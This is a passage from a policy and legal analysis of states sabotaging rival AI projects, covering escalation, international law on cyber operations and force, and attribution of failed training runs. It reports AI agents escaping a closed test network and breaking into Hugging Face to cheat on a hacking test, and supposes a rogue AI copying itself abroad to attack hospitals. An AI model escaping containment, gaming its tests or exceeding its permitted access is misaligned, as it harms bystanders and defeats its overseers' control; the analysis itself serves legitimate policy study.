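Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade. Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* describes this as a large-scale strike aimed at weakening the regime's military and strategic capabilities. Iran's retaliation across the region included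 the drones that hit Amazon's data centres. The 2025 strikes had left the nuclear dispute unsettled and given everyone else less information about what Iran still had. They do not by themselves explain the 2026 war, because the three governments had many other quarrels.

An analyst who counted responses for only two months after each attack would therefore find much more restraint than one who counted for ten years. For AI, the slower effects could matter most. If a government sabotages a project to delay it, the project may later move to a guarded site, with fewer foreign contacts and a larger budget.

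### Attackers choose their victims

States also tend to attack when they expect little retaliation. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor while Iraq was fighting Iran. In 2007 it bombed a reactor in Syria, another weaker state, and stayed silent about the raid. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but both governments decided against it. These two cases most resemble an attack by one great power on another's AI project, but because neither attack happened, there is no aftermath to study.

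The record of past attacks can greatly understate the risk of war if attackers chose targets they expected not to fight back. Suppose half of all possible targets would go to war if attacked and half would do nothing. Attackers can tell which is which 90 percent of the time, and they strike only the targets they expect to do nothing. Out of every 100 possible targets, they will strike 45 that do nothing and 5 that go to war. One attack in ten will then lead to war, although half of the possible targets would have fought. These invented numbers show why a government should not apply the average outcome of past attacks to a target that earlier governments would have left alone.

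The same caution applies to cyber operations. If planners rejected the operations most likely to provoke a war, the 272 recorded cases would include few of them. Secrecy also distorts the record in both directions, because it hides both attacks that victims quietly tolerated and any private decisions to retaliate.

### Military work in commercial buildings

*Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) lists agreed definitions, long precedent and open acts among the things that strengthen a threshold. Secret attacks on AI projects have none of these. Several features of AI targets could also lead a victim to see a limited attack as something larger.

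One reason a limited attack may not stay limited is that armed forces use commercial data centres. An attack meant only to stop a training run may also interrupt a service that commanders depend on. The commanders cannot tell whether the interruption was the purpose of the attack or a side effect, and if they assume it was the purpose, they may move forces or strike first.

American officials already worry about losing such services. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, recalled being alarmed that AI software might stop working during a war and leave people at risk. Software that used AI had just helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of Iranian targets in a few days.

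There are good practical reasons to think the danger is smaller. Cloud companies design their services so that customers can move work between sites, and a careful military would not leave an essential task in one building. The largest training sites also do different work from the smaller ones that answer requests, so an attack on a site used only for training might not affect military services at all. But the attacker might not be able to know this in advance, since armed forces rarely publish where their data is.

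### When damage looks like preparation for a larger attack

James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) describes a similar danger in nuclear forces. Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces depend on the same equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect a nuclear attack on the United States and also help defend against conventional missiles in a regional war. An enemy might attack them only to weaken that missile defense. Washington would then lose part of its nuclear warning in the middle of a war and might conclude that the enemy was preparing to use nuclear weapons, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning."

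An attack on AI could cause the same mistake if the damaged system helped to analyse warning data or carry military orders. Even an intrusion that causes no damage might be enough, because hackers must enter a network before they can either spy on it or disable it, and the victim may be unable to tell which they plan to do. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, who examine this problem in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), note that analysts worry most about a state discovering in a crisis that its rival has entered its nuclear command networks. A sudden computer failure could also plausibly be the first stage of an air raid. The United States has acknowledged combining cyber operations with its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, according to RUSI's *Control, Alt, Influence*.

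War games offer some reassurance. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game with 580 players that varied what teams knew about weaknesses in their own and the enemy's nuclear command systems. Fear of being vulnerable did not push players into immediate nuclear use, but teams that were confident they could hack the enemy's systems planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Governments also have strong reasons to keep nuclear command separate from commercial computing. Acton, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, thinks cyber interference with nuclear forces and their command systems is the most serious route to escalation and that other cyber vulnerabilities pose smaller risks. If so, sabotage of an ordinary AI company is less dangerous than the nuclear comparison suggests, provided that it stays inside the company's network.

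### Hosts and owners in third states

An attacker may choose a data centre in a third country to avoid hitting its main rival at home, but doing so involves at least one more government. Suppose China disabled an American-owned data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia might ask the United States for protection, and Washington might feel obliged to help, partly because other countries with American data centres would be watching. Sending air defences or cyber specialists to Malaysia would be horizontal escalation, and Beijing could see them as a new American military foothold.

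Distance from both homelands can also limit escalation. During the Korean War, American leaders kept their bombers from attacking bases in Manchuria even though Chinese troops were killing Americans in Korea. Both sides found it useful to confine the fighting to Korea. The United States and China might similarly treat losses in a third country as less serious than losses at home. The host might also press both of them to stop, since most hosts have little to gain from a war between their two largest trading partners. Fighting confined to the host country would still endanger its citizens, who live near the targets.

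### Power failures

Large data centres use so much electricity that an attack on one could harm people who have nothing to do with AI. An attack on the site's power supply might also cut off its neighbours. Even an attack that only stops the machines could cause a blackout, because a grid must match supply to demand from moment to moment, and a sudden drop in demand can force generators to shut down. In a blackout, water pumps fail and hospitals lose power once their backup generators run out of fuel. An attack meant only to delay a training run could therefore kill people and leave the targeted country's government facing a grieving public. In Shandler and colleagues' experiment, deaths made viewers as eager to retaliate for a cyberattack as for a bomb.

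Grids can survive such shocks. In July 2024 a power line fault in Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. That load was about twice the estimated demand of Project Rainier, the Indiana site that serves Anthropic. Grid operators had to correct the surplus, but there was no blackout. A similar shock would be much more dangerous to a weak grid on a very hot day. Some new data centres also have their own power stations. The public may also react less strongly to deaths that come days later and through several steps than to people killed by an explosion, and Schneider notes that direct effects make a firmer threshold than cascading ones.

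### Automated responses

Software already detects intrusions and responds before any person sees them, usually within the owner's network, for example by blocking an account or disconnecting a machine. A government could go further and let software attack the computers from which an intrusion seems to come. If hackers had taken over a hospital's computers and used them for the intrusion, the automatic response would harm a bystander. If the other side had similar software, it would detect a new attack and respond in turn. The two systems could exchange many attacks before officials on either side understood how the first one began.

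In the nuclear game that Schneider and her colleagues ran, some teams that worried their command systems were vulnerable wanted to automate decisions or delegate them in advance, so that they could still respond after a cyberattack. This would protect deterrence but raise the risk of an accidental launch.

Governments have good reasons not to give software that much freedom. An automatic counterattack would use up cyber weapons that took months to prepare, and it might destroy access that the intelligence services wanted to keep. The Lonergans' reasons for human restraint also apply to the officials who decide what to automate. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The more likely problem is that a defence system disconnects a large network to protect it and so interrupts vital services. The victim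 may then count the interruption as part of the attack.

### Believing that survival is at stake

All of the restraint described so far could disappear if the victim's leaders thought their country's survival depended on the project. A victim normally compares the harm already done with the harm a wider conflict would cause. Leaders who expect the saboteur to dominate them within a few years have a reason to fight early, as declining states do, because their position will be weaker later. They may also think it dangerous to make a small reply that fails to stop the next attack. In his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

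The attacker may not realize how strongly the victim feels. *The cyber spiral?*, a Stanford dissertation based partly on war games, found that players underestimated their opponents' resolve more often than they overestimated it. Moves that players might have used as signals did little to correct these misjudgments.

On the other hand, a sabotaged AI project is rarely a final defeat. The victim usually keeps its researchers, most of its chips and all of its nuclear weapons. If it can rebuild within a year or two, its leaders do not have to choose immediately between submission and war. Iraq in 1981 and Iran in June 2025 both lost facilities that their leaders considered vital, yet each showed restraint toward the country that had bombed it last. Fear explains some of this restraint, since both were weak states facing stronger ones. But a nuclear-armed victim would also have more to lose from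 a war and less reason to fear conquest. The belief that survival is at stake is the most dangerous of these features because it can turn any of the others into a reason for war. There is also less evidence about it than about the others, since no state has yet lost a project it thought would decide its future.

### One disruption, three outcomes

Suppose American intelligence concludes in 2028 that a Chinese company is close to automating its AI research at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The US government orders a covert operation that makes the company's training run fail repeatedly. The operation injures nobody and leaves the buildings intact. The planners do not know that the Chinese navy also uses the site to analyse satellite images.

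The company's engineers may never suspect sabotage. They blame a new batch of chips, replace some of them, and finish the run nine weeks late. Beijing does not know that anything has happened, so there is no crisis. The following year, a security review finds the American code. Beijing announces nothing, but it moves the next project to several guarded sites, bars foreign staff and gives the company more money. Washington has gained nine weeks but can no longer observe the project. The sabotage would have led to much of what followed the attack on Osirak, even though no shots were fired.

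In another version, investigators find the code within two weeks and Chinese intelligence blames the United States. Relations are fairly calm. Xi's advisers agree that they must respond, but none wants a war over a delayed model. Chinese hackers already have access to an American AI company, and they interrupt its service for two days. The Commerce Ministry also halts exports of a metal that American chipmakers need. American officials recognise the interruption as retaliation and decide not to answer it. The dispute continues in trade talks. This outcome most resembles the record of cyber conflict, and it depends on both sides treating the two-day interruption as the end of the exchange.

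Now suppose the same operation takes effect while Chinese ships are surrounding Taiwan in a large exercise. The American code slows the whole site, and the Chinese navy loses its satellite analysis just as two American aircraft carriers approach. Investigators find a second American intrusion, at a company that maintains part of China's missile-warning network. The intrusion is for espionage, but nobody in Beijing can be sure of that. Chinese commanders report that the United States is blinding them before an attack.

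Beijing orders its mobile nuclear missiles out of their garrisons so that a first strike cannot destroy them. American satellites detect the movement. Washington knows it has planned no attack, so it sees no defensive reason for the move, and the US president puts bombers on alert. Chinese commanders take the alert as confirmation that an attack is coming and ask to disrupt the carriers' communications. Beijing instead chooses what it considers a smaller step and disables an American-owned data centre in Malaysia that it believes the US Navy uses. The failure spreads to the local grid, and eleven patients die in a hospital that loses power. Malaysia asks for American help. Four days after a training run failed in Inner Mongolia, the US president's advisers, most of whom have never heard of the operation that started the crisis, are discussing which Chinese military unit to strike.

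## When does international law allow a state to disable an AI system abroad?

Lawyers would rank the acts in that last crisis differently than either government did. Washington's sabotage probably fell short of a use of force, but Malaysia could argue that Beijing's supposedly smaller step was an armed attack because it caused deaths in a Malaysian hospital.

The main rules come from the United Nations Charter, a treaty that binds almost every state, and from customary law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. No treaty deals specifically with attacks on AI systems, so governments and scholars reason from older rules, and much of their detailed reasoning concerns cyber operations.

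### From an unfriendly act to an armed attack

A state may normally refuse to sell chips to a foreign customer, because international law gives nobody a general right to another country's goods. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Australia defines the term this way in its position on cyber law, one of many collected by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. A state that has promised to supply the goods in a trade agreement has less freedom to refuse, though such agreements often let members restrict trade for security reasons.

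The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits this category fairly well, since the government was restricting what a domestic company could offer. The November chip rule is harder to place because it regulates dealings between foreign data centres and Chinese customers. China objects to it as "long-arm jurisdiction", in effect claiming that the United States has no authority over those dealings.

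Governments disagree about what counts as a breach of sovereignty. France's defence ministry holds that any effect a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means is a breach, according to its position as reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. Britain does not think that sovereignty alone creates a specific rule for cyber operations. Below the level of force, the UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) applies the ban on coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. The paper's examples of such coercion are attacks on elections, the financial system and essential medical services. The Israeli government's *Israel’s approach on the Application of International Law to Cyberspace* accepts a firm rule of territorial sovereignty but questions how it applies to networks, because governments often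 use computers in other countries without anyone objecting.

If American hackers secretly ruined a French company's training run but left the machines intact, France would therefore consider the operation unlawful. Under the British approach, its legality would depend on whether the hackers had coerced the French state. Sabotage that looks like a software fault doesn't pressure a government to change its policy, so it might not count as coercion. A French lawyer could reply that it is coercive because it deprives the French of a choice about their country's technology.

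Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated armed attacks as the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from lesser incidents by their "scale and effects". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the same standard to cyber operations. Two groups of experts drafted its 154 rules and commentary as a tool for analysing such operations, not as a treaty.

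Under the manual's test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. The same comparison decides whether it is an armed attack. Destroying an electrical transformer with code is therefore treated much like destroying it with explosives. For operations that cause no physical damage, the experts suggested weighing factors such as the harm's severity, how directly it followed and whether the operation had a military character.

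| Act | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips or cloud access | Retorsion | A treaty promise to supply them |
| Remote disabling of hardware | Retorsion if a company stops a service it runs at home; perhaps a breach of sovereignty if a command shuts down machines abroad | Deaths in a hospital that relied on the machines |
| Covert degradation | A breach of sovereignty in the French view, uncertain in the British one | A military target, or a spoiled model that later causes physical harm |
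| Openly damaging cyber operation | A use of force if it destroys equipment | Many deaths or the failure of essential services, which could make it an armed attack |
| Physical attack | A use of force, and usually an armed attack | Very slight damage, which leaves room for argument |

The boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. Israel considers a cyber operation a use of force only if it is expected to cause physical damage, injury or death. France does not require physical damage, and gives the example of breaking into military systems to weaken French defences. It also accepts that a cyberattack causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack. But it excludes limited or reversible effects, so ruining a training run worth billions might not qualify, because the owner can start again. According to the French position, no state had classified a cyberattack against itself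 as an armed attack by 2019.

The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, whereas France limits that right to the gravest uses of force. If Chinese hackers burned out the cooling plant of one data centre in Texas, the United States might believe it could lawfully respond with force, and France might disagree.

A strike on a data centre in Malaysia is primarily an attack on Malaysia, even if an American company owns it. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that other states may use force in a victim's defence only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. Malaysia could therefore deny the United States that justification by staying silent, although the United States might claim that it was the real target.

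### Is a rival's future AI an imminent threat?

Britain accepts self-defence against an armed attack that is imminent or under way. France allows self-defence before a cyberattack only in exceptional cases, when the attack is about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner" and would be serious enough, and it expressly rejects preventive self-defence. The classic test, which predates the UN Charter, comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

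A rival's training run falls far short of that test, because even if the run succeeds, the rival's government may never decide to attack. Israel made a comparable claim of self-defence after it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that powerful states will see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". They may be right about how leaders will feel, but the prediction is about a rival that already has superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja's plan depends on sabotaging the project before then.

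Some lawyers interpret imminence more loosely. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought a state could act in its last feasible window of opportunity, even if the attack was not about to begin. This interpretation is the most helpful to a government that expects to be defenceless once its rival succeeds. But the experts also required the other side to be clearly committed to an armed attack, and a company does not make that commitment by training a model.

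In 2002, the George W. Bush administration argued for adapting the idea of imminence to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Some legal scholars would go further and allow force against a latent threat from AI-controlled weapons if the potential harm were grave enough. Others respond that AI changes how governments decide to fight but not the threshold for self-defence.

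There is a serious argument for the looser view, because the old test suited armies that took days to gather at a border. But both sides in an AI race could use the looser view at the same time. Under it, Beijing could lawfully bomb an American laboratory because the laboratory might succeed first, and Washington could lawfully bomb a Chinese one for the same reason.

A government might instead argue that a threat to its survival justifies using force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence where a state's survival was at stake. But the judges were discussing which weapons a state could use in self-defence, and did not suggest that fear for its survival could justify force without an attack.

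### Countermeasures and the duty to warn

A state that has no right to use force may still be able to respond to another state's breach of international law by breaking an obligation other than the ban on force. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the rules for these responses, called countermeasures. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

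A countermeasure must respond to a prior breach of international law, as Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) explains. Developing a powerful AI breaks no general rule of international law, so a state cannot justify sabotage as a countermeasure to development alone. Austria's position, in CCDCOE's collection, rules out preventive cyber measures before any wrongful act. A state that sabotaged an AI project would instead have to argue that its operation broke no rule, which the British view of sovereignty might allow.

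The victim of sabotage is in a stronger legal position. If Chinese hackers unlawfully wrecked an American training run, the United States could respond by interfering with a Chinese government network or suspending an obligation it owed China under a treaty. It could not use force, and the harm it caused would have to be in proportion to the injury it suffered. Its purpose would have to be to make China stop or repair the damage, not to punish it. That requirement can be hard to meet when the sabotage ended weeks before anyone found it. The UK government says that a series of brief cyber operations may together form a breach that justifies a response.

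A small country that hosts data centres may lack the means to take countermeasures, and France holds that other states may not take them on a victim's behalf. Allies can still help with repairs. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Costa Rica sought technical assistance from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain, according to Chatham House.

Under Article 52 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the injured state must call on the other state to meet its obligations, give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate before it takes them. It may omit the notice and the offer, but not the call to comply, when it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights.

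France and Austria stay fairly close to this text. Both accept that a state may act without notice when a cyber operation makes the matter urgent. Britain goes further and says that even the call to comply is not always compulsory, because a warning could expose secret capabilities and ruin the countermeasure. In an earlier statement, quoted in CCDCOE's *Talk:Countermeasures*, Britain acknowledged that it was departing from the Commission on this point. Israel also denies that there is an absolute duty to notify. Roy Schöndorf, then its deputy attorney-general, argued in a 2020 speech reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal that notice is better suited to trade disputes, where a warning does not stop the injured state from acting later.

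A state that relies on the exception for urgency should soon be able to explain itself, because the urgency passes. But a state can claim a need for secrecy in almost any cyber operation, and the claim may last for years. A countermeasure is also supposed to change the other government's behaviour, and that government may not recognise a secret one as a message. The covert steps on MAIM's escalation ladder have the same weakness.

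The published positions of a few states also do not settle the law for all states. CCDCOE records Brazil's doubts that the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures are customary law. The study *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities* found that most states with detailed positions on cyber law were western. China may not accept an exception that the United Kingdom and Israel accept.

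### An out-of-control system in a blameless country

In a hypothetical case, an AI system built in California escapes its operators' control, copies itself to rented servers in Kenya and starts disrupting hospitals in India. Kenya's government did not build the system or know it was there.

India should ask Kenya for help first. A state that freely agrees to an act on its territory cannot later call that act a breach. Kenya could invite Indian specialists to shut down the servers or order the data centre to cut their power. This would often be the fastest and legally safest remedy, since Kenya has no reason to protect the system.

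Kenya may also have a duty to act. Due diligence requires a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. France considers this duty binding in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel say it has not become customary law there. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* also lists New Zealand and Canada as treating it as voluntary, although its own analysis assumes that the duty is binding. The UN's version refers to "internationally wrongful acts", and the acts of an AI system that no state controls may not qualify. Broader versions would include such a system because they cover any serious violation of another state's rights.

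If Kenya learned about the system and refused to act, France's interpretation of international law would permit countermeasures but not force. The United States and several other governments have claimed a right to use force against armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, a doctrine France rejects. A government could try to extend that claim to an out-of-control AI system, but the analogy between a militia's camp and a server company in Nairobi is weak.

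If Kenya is blameless and nobody there can respond in time, necessity is a more suitable argument for India. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may plead necessity even against a country that has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. France also holds that the measures must remain peaceful.

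India could probably invoke necessity to justify a command that shut down the affected servers, provided the servers did little else of importance, but it could not justify a missile strike. It might have to compensate the owners for lost business. The United States might find necessity harder to invoke than India would, if careless American regulation had helped the system escape. The countries that develop the most powerful AI, and may know best how to stop it, could therefore have the weakest claim to necessity.

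The word "imminent" is also difficult to apply to a plea of necessity. In 1997 Hungary pleaded necessity to defend abandoning a joint dam project with Slovakia. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable, and it found Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain. A forecast that an AI system will escape control in three years would probably fail for the same reason, but evidence that one has already disabled a hospital would be much stronger.

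Drastic measures would be hardest to justify because of what they would do to uninvolved countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States might do quickly and alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the pulse damages electronics on the ground. In the paper's extreme example, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Distant countries could lose power and communications, and without advance notice the operation would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

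Shutting down the global internet would interrupt payments, public safety services and industrial controls, and would probably require help from organisations in many countries. The remaining option is specialised AI that spreads through networks to remove the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, but this AI might also escape control.

Measures like these would normally fail Article 25 because they would harm other states' essential interests. The United States could answer that a system endangering everyone endangers those states too, so disabling it would leave them better off. That would be a strong argument if the measures were sure to work, but Vermeer thinks none of the three is likely to be reliable. He says that when the authorities know which sites to target, less destructive responses, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.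 Such responses would also be much easier to defend under Article 25.

### Mixed civilian and military data centres in war

The law of armed conflict governs what each side in a war may attack. It applies equally to both sides, so whether an attack complies with it does not depend on which side illegally started the war.

A data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and damaging it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an army must be using that particular site, or be almost certain to use it, and that a contract with the owner is not enough. Processing military intelligence or running military AI there would qualify. An enemy could not lawfully bomb a site merely because a model trained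 there before the war now guides drones from somewhere else.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* cites Ukraine's Delta battlefield system and the American Maven Smart System, which Amazon hosts, as examples of military software on commercial clouds. But American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, and nobody has shown publicly that any army used the Gulf data centres Iran struck. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin thought it "very likely" that the infrastructure was purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes only that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful.

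Iran's own explanation weakens its case. State television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's forces. An attacker has to establish that role before striking, and under the prevailing view it must treat the site as civilian if doubt remains.

Suppose an army rents 50 of the 1,000 servers in a building, and those 50 make the building a military objective. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that the attacker may treat the whole building as the target and need not count the other 950 servers as civilian damage, though it must still consider staff and neighbours. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must also weigh the damage to the civilian servers and look for a less harmful method, perhaps a cyber operation against only the army's 50. If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere,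 destroying the building gains the attacker little, which makes extensive civilian damage harder to justify.

A foreseeable loss of critical medical care counts in this calculation, but civilians' trouble with banking apps does not unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. An attacker often cannot find out which services a building supports, because the owner's security measures hide that information. They may hide it even when the customer is a hospital.

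Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation is an "attack" to which these targeting rules apply. Israel counts an operation only if it is expected to cause injury, death or more than trivial physical damage. France also counts one that merely stops a system from working, if the other side has to do something to restore it. Code that freezes a data centre for two days could therefore fall under the rules on civilian targets in France's view but not in Israel's. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* also raises the questions of whether stored data can itself be a military objective and when data centre staff lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

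SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, and that governments and operators must take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. The law already requires warring states to do what they feasibly can to protect civilians from attacks. The simplest way to do this is to keep military work out of civilian buildings. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

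Warring states also may not attack neutral territory. In return, a neutral state must not let either side use its territory as a base for military operations. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war, it may leave its telegraph and telephone lines open to both sides if it treats them equally, but it may not let either side set up a military communications station. A public cloud resembles the telephone lines, while a closed data hall that runs one army's targeting software looks more like the station. Many lawyers would let the other side act against such a hall if the neutral state could not or would not end the military use.

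The law is unclear on where a commercial cloud with some military customers falls between these two. An attacker that misjudges this may end up in a conflict with another state. Just Security concludes that Iran undeniably began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by hitting targets there that were not American military facilities.

### What legality changes

A government that calls a cyber operation an armed attack makes restraint harder. The phrase appears in Article 51 of the UN Charter and in NATO's founding treaty, so using it invites allies to join in and leads the public to expect a forceful response. If the same government calls the operation a breach of sovereignty, it can protest or take countermeasures without seeming to back down. Sometimes the facts allow either description, and leaders can choose the one that suits the response they want.

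Legal arguments also influence which other states will help. A country is more likely to provide bases or join sanctions if it accepts the victim's legal argument. An attacker will find it easier to keep other governments neutral if it warned the state hosting the AI system, sought its consent and used the least harmful method. Much of this depends on what each side can prove about who was responsible.

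The Security Council can seldom settle whether such an action was lawful when the United States or China is involved, because each can veto its resolutions. Even when the council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, it imposed no sanctions. No international court has automatic jurisdiction over disputes between the United States and China, so each government would decide for itself whether its actions were legal.

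A state with a sound legal case can still face retaliation, because the other side can always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts. If China revived its ban on gallium exports in response to the American chip rule, each government could describe its own measure as an ordinary export control, and both could go on to impose harsher measures without breaking the law.

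## Can the target tell who acted, or whether anyone did?

A government cannot lawfully take countermeasures until it knows who harmed it. When an AI system fails, its owner may not know whether the cause was a fault or an attack. If it was an attack, investigators need to establish which machines the attackers used, who operated those machines, and whether a government ordered the operation.

Investigators may be able to answer only part of the question of who acted. They might prove that a server in Singapore attacked a laboratory in California without knowing who had rented the server. They might then identify the hacker who rented it but not know whether he worked for the Chinese government, for a company or for himself. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, which draws on interviews with investigators in companies and government, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of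 degree, and that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones.

### What investigators look for

To tell an attack from a fault, engineers look for signs of entry, such as known malicious programs or unauthorised accounts. They can also rerun the failed work on other machines to see whether the problem returns. This may take only hours if the intruder was careless, but for some time Iran could mistake the damage from Stuxnet for faulty equipment. Rid and Buchanan point out that organisations usually investigate harder when they can see more damage. An owner who thinks a cheap part has failed will replace it without investigating further.

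Network records often show within days which machines an attack came from, so attackers hijack other people's computers or rent servers abroad. The company that owns a rented server may have customer records that can help investigators, though a foreign company may refuse to share them.

Investigators usually identify the operators through their habits and mistakes. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online nickname to a man's photo album, then matched details in the photos to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. American prosecutors noticed that members of another Chinese unit switched off their attack software at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that work schedules and language settings are easy to fake.

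Investigators seldom find evidence of a government's orders in the damaged network. After spies broke into the Pentagon and NASA in the late 1990s, American investigators combined network records with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked archived aerial images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment, and eventually blamed the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can gather enough intelligence to attribute the most sophisticated operations. A smaller country that hosts a foreign data centre might therefore depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to tell it.

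Leaders may decide how to respond before they know who acted, or whether anyone did. The NotPetya malware spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage. The United States, Britain and four other governments did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, about eight months later. In the Taiwan crisis imagined earlier, the president's advisers were discussing which Chinese unit to strike four days after the training run failed.

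Physical attacks are usually easier to attribute. Syria could recognise the aircraft that bombed its reactor in 2007 as Israeli without knowing who flew them.

### Why a failed training run proves little

Large training runs are often interrupted. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or nearly eight a day. Most had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 47 times a day, although newer equipment may be more reliable. A chip can also produce wrong results without reporting an error, which might harm the model without stopping the run, and a careful saboteur would want much the same effect.

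Suppose a company believes that 2 percent of its failures are sabotage. Its engineers then find a suspicious pattern, such as errors that occur only at the most valuable stage of a run. They judge the pattern ten times likelier under sabotage than under an ordinary fault. If p is the share of failures that the company thought were sabotage before it saw the pattern, the probability of sabotage is now

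10p / (10p + 1 − p)

If p is 0.02, a failure that shows the pattern has about a 17 percent chance of being sabotage. The chance is this low because ordinary faults are much more common than sabotage. Out of 1,000 failures, 20 would be sabotage and 980 would be faults. If the pattern appears in half of the sabotage cases and 5 percent of the faults, the engineers will see it in 10 sabotage cases and 49 faults.

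Now suppose that relations with China have become tense and the company's security advisers raise the starting figure to 20 percent. The same evidence then raises it to about 71 percent. To reach 71 percent from the original 2 percent, the engineers would have needed evidence roughly 120 times as likely under sabotage as without it.

Raising the starting figure can be reasonable, since rivals may well attempt more sabotage in a crisis. But the change came from a political judgement, not from anything the engineers found in the data centre, and a president who is given the 71 percent may take it for a technical finding. If 5 percent of ordinary faults produce the pattern, a run like Meta's would show it about 21 times in 54 days without any sabotage, and in a calm month the staff might ignore all of those failures.

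Further evidence would help most if it came from an independent source. Two unrelated patterns, each ten times more likely with sabotage than without it, would raise the probability of sabotage from the original 2 percent to about 67 percent. But a single bad batch of chips can produce several odd patterns, and an anxious analyst might count each as independent evidence.

Rid and Buchanan distrust mathematical models of cyber conflict, which they think can hide a lack of insight behind precise figures. No company knows what share of its failures are sabotage, so nobody should use this formula to decide whether to retaliate. But the formula does show that an American and a Chinese analyst could both study the same records competently and reach opposite conclusions. Rid and Buchanan use an invented case to describe a similar danger. Saudi investigators discover that Saudi Shia activists attacked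 the state oil company and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them.

### Agents that attack without orders

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many steps it chooses itself. Agents create a new difficulty because a company's machines can now carry out a real attack that nobody at the company or in its government intended.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing its AI agents' hacking skills inside a closed network. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions.

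Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI software that sorts its security alerts. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that autonomous agents had carried out the attack but that Hugging Face did not know which model powered them. The company had also informed law enforcement.

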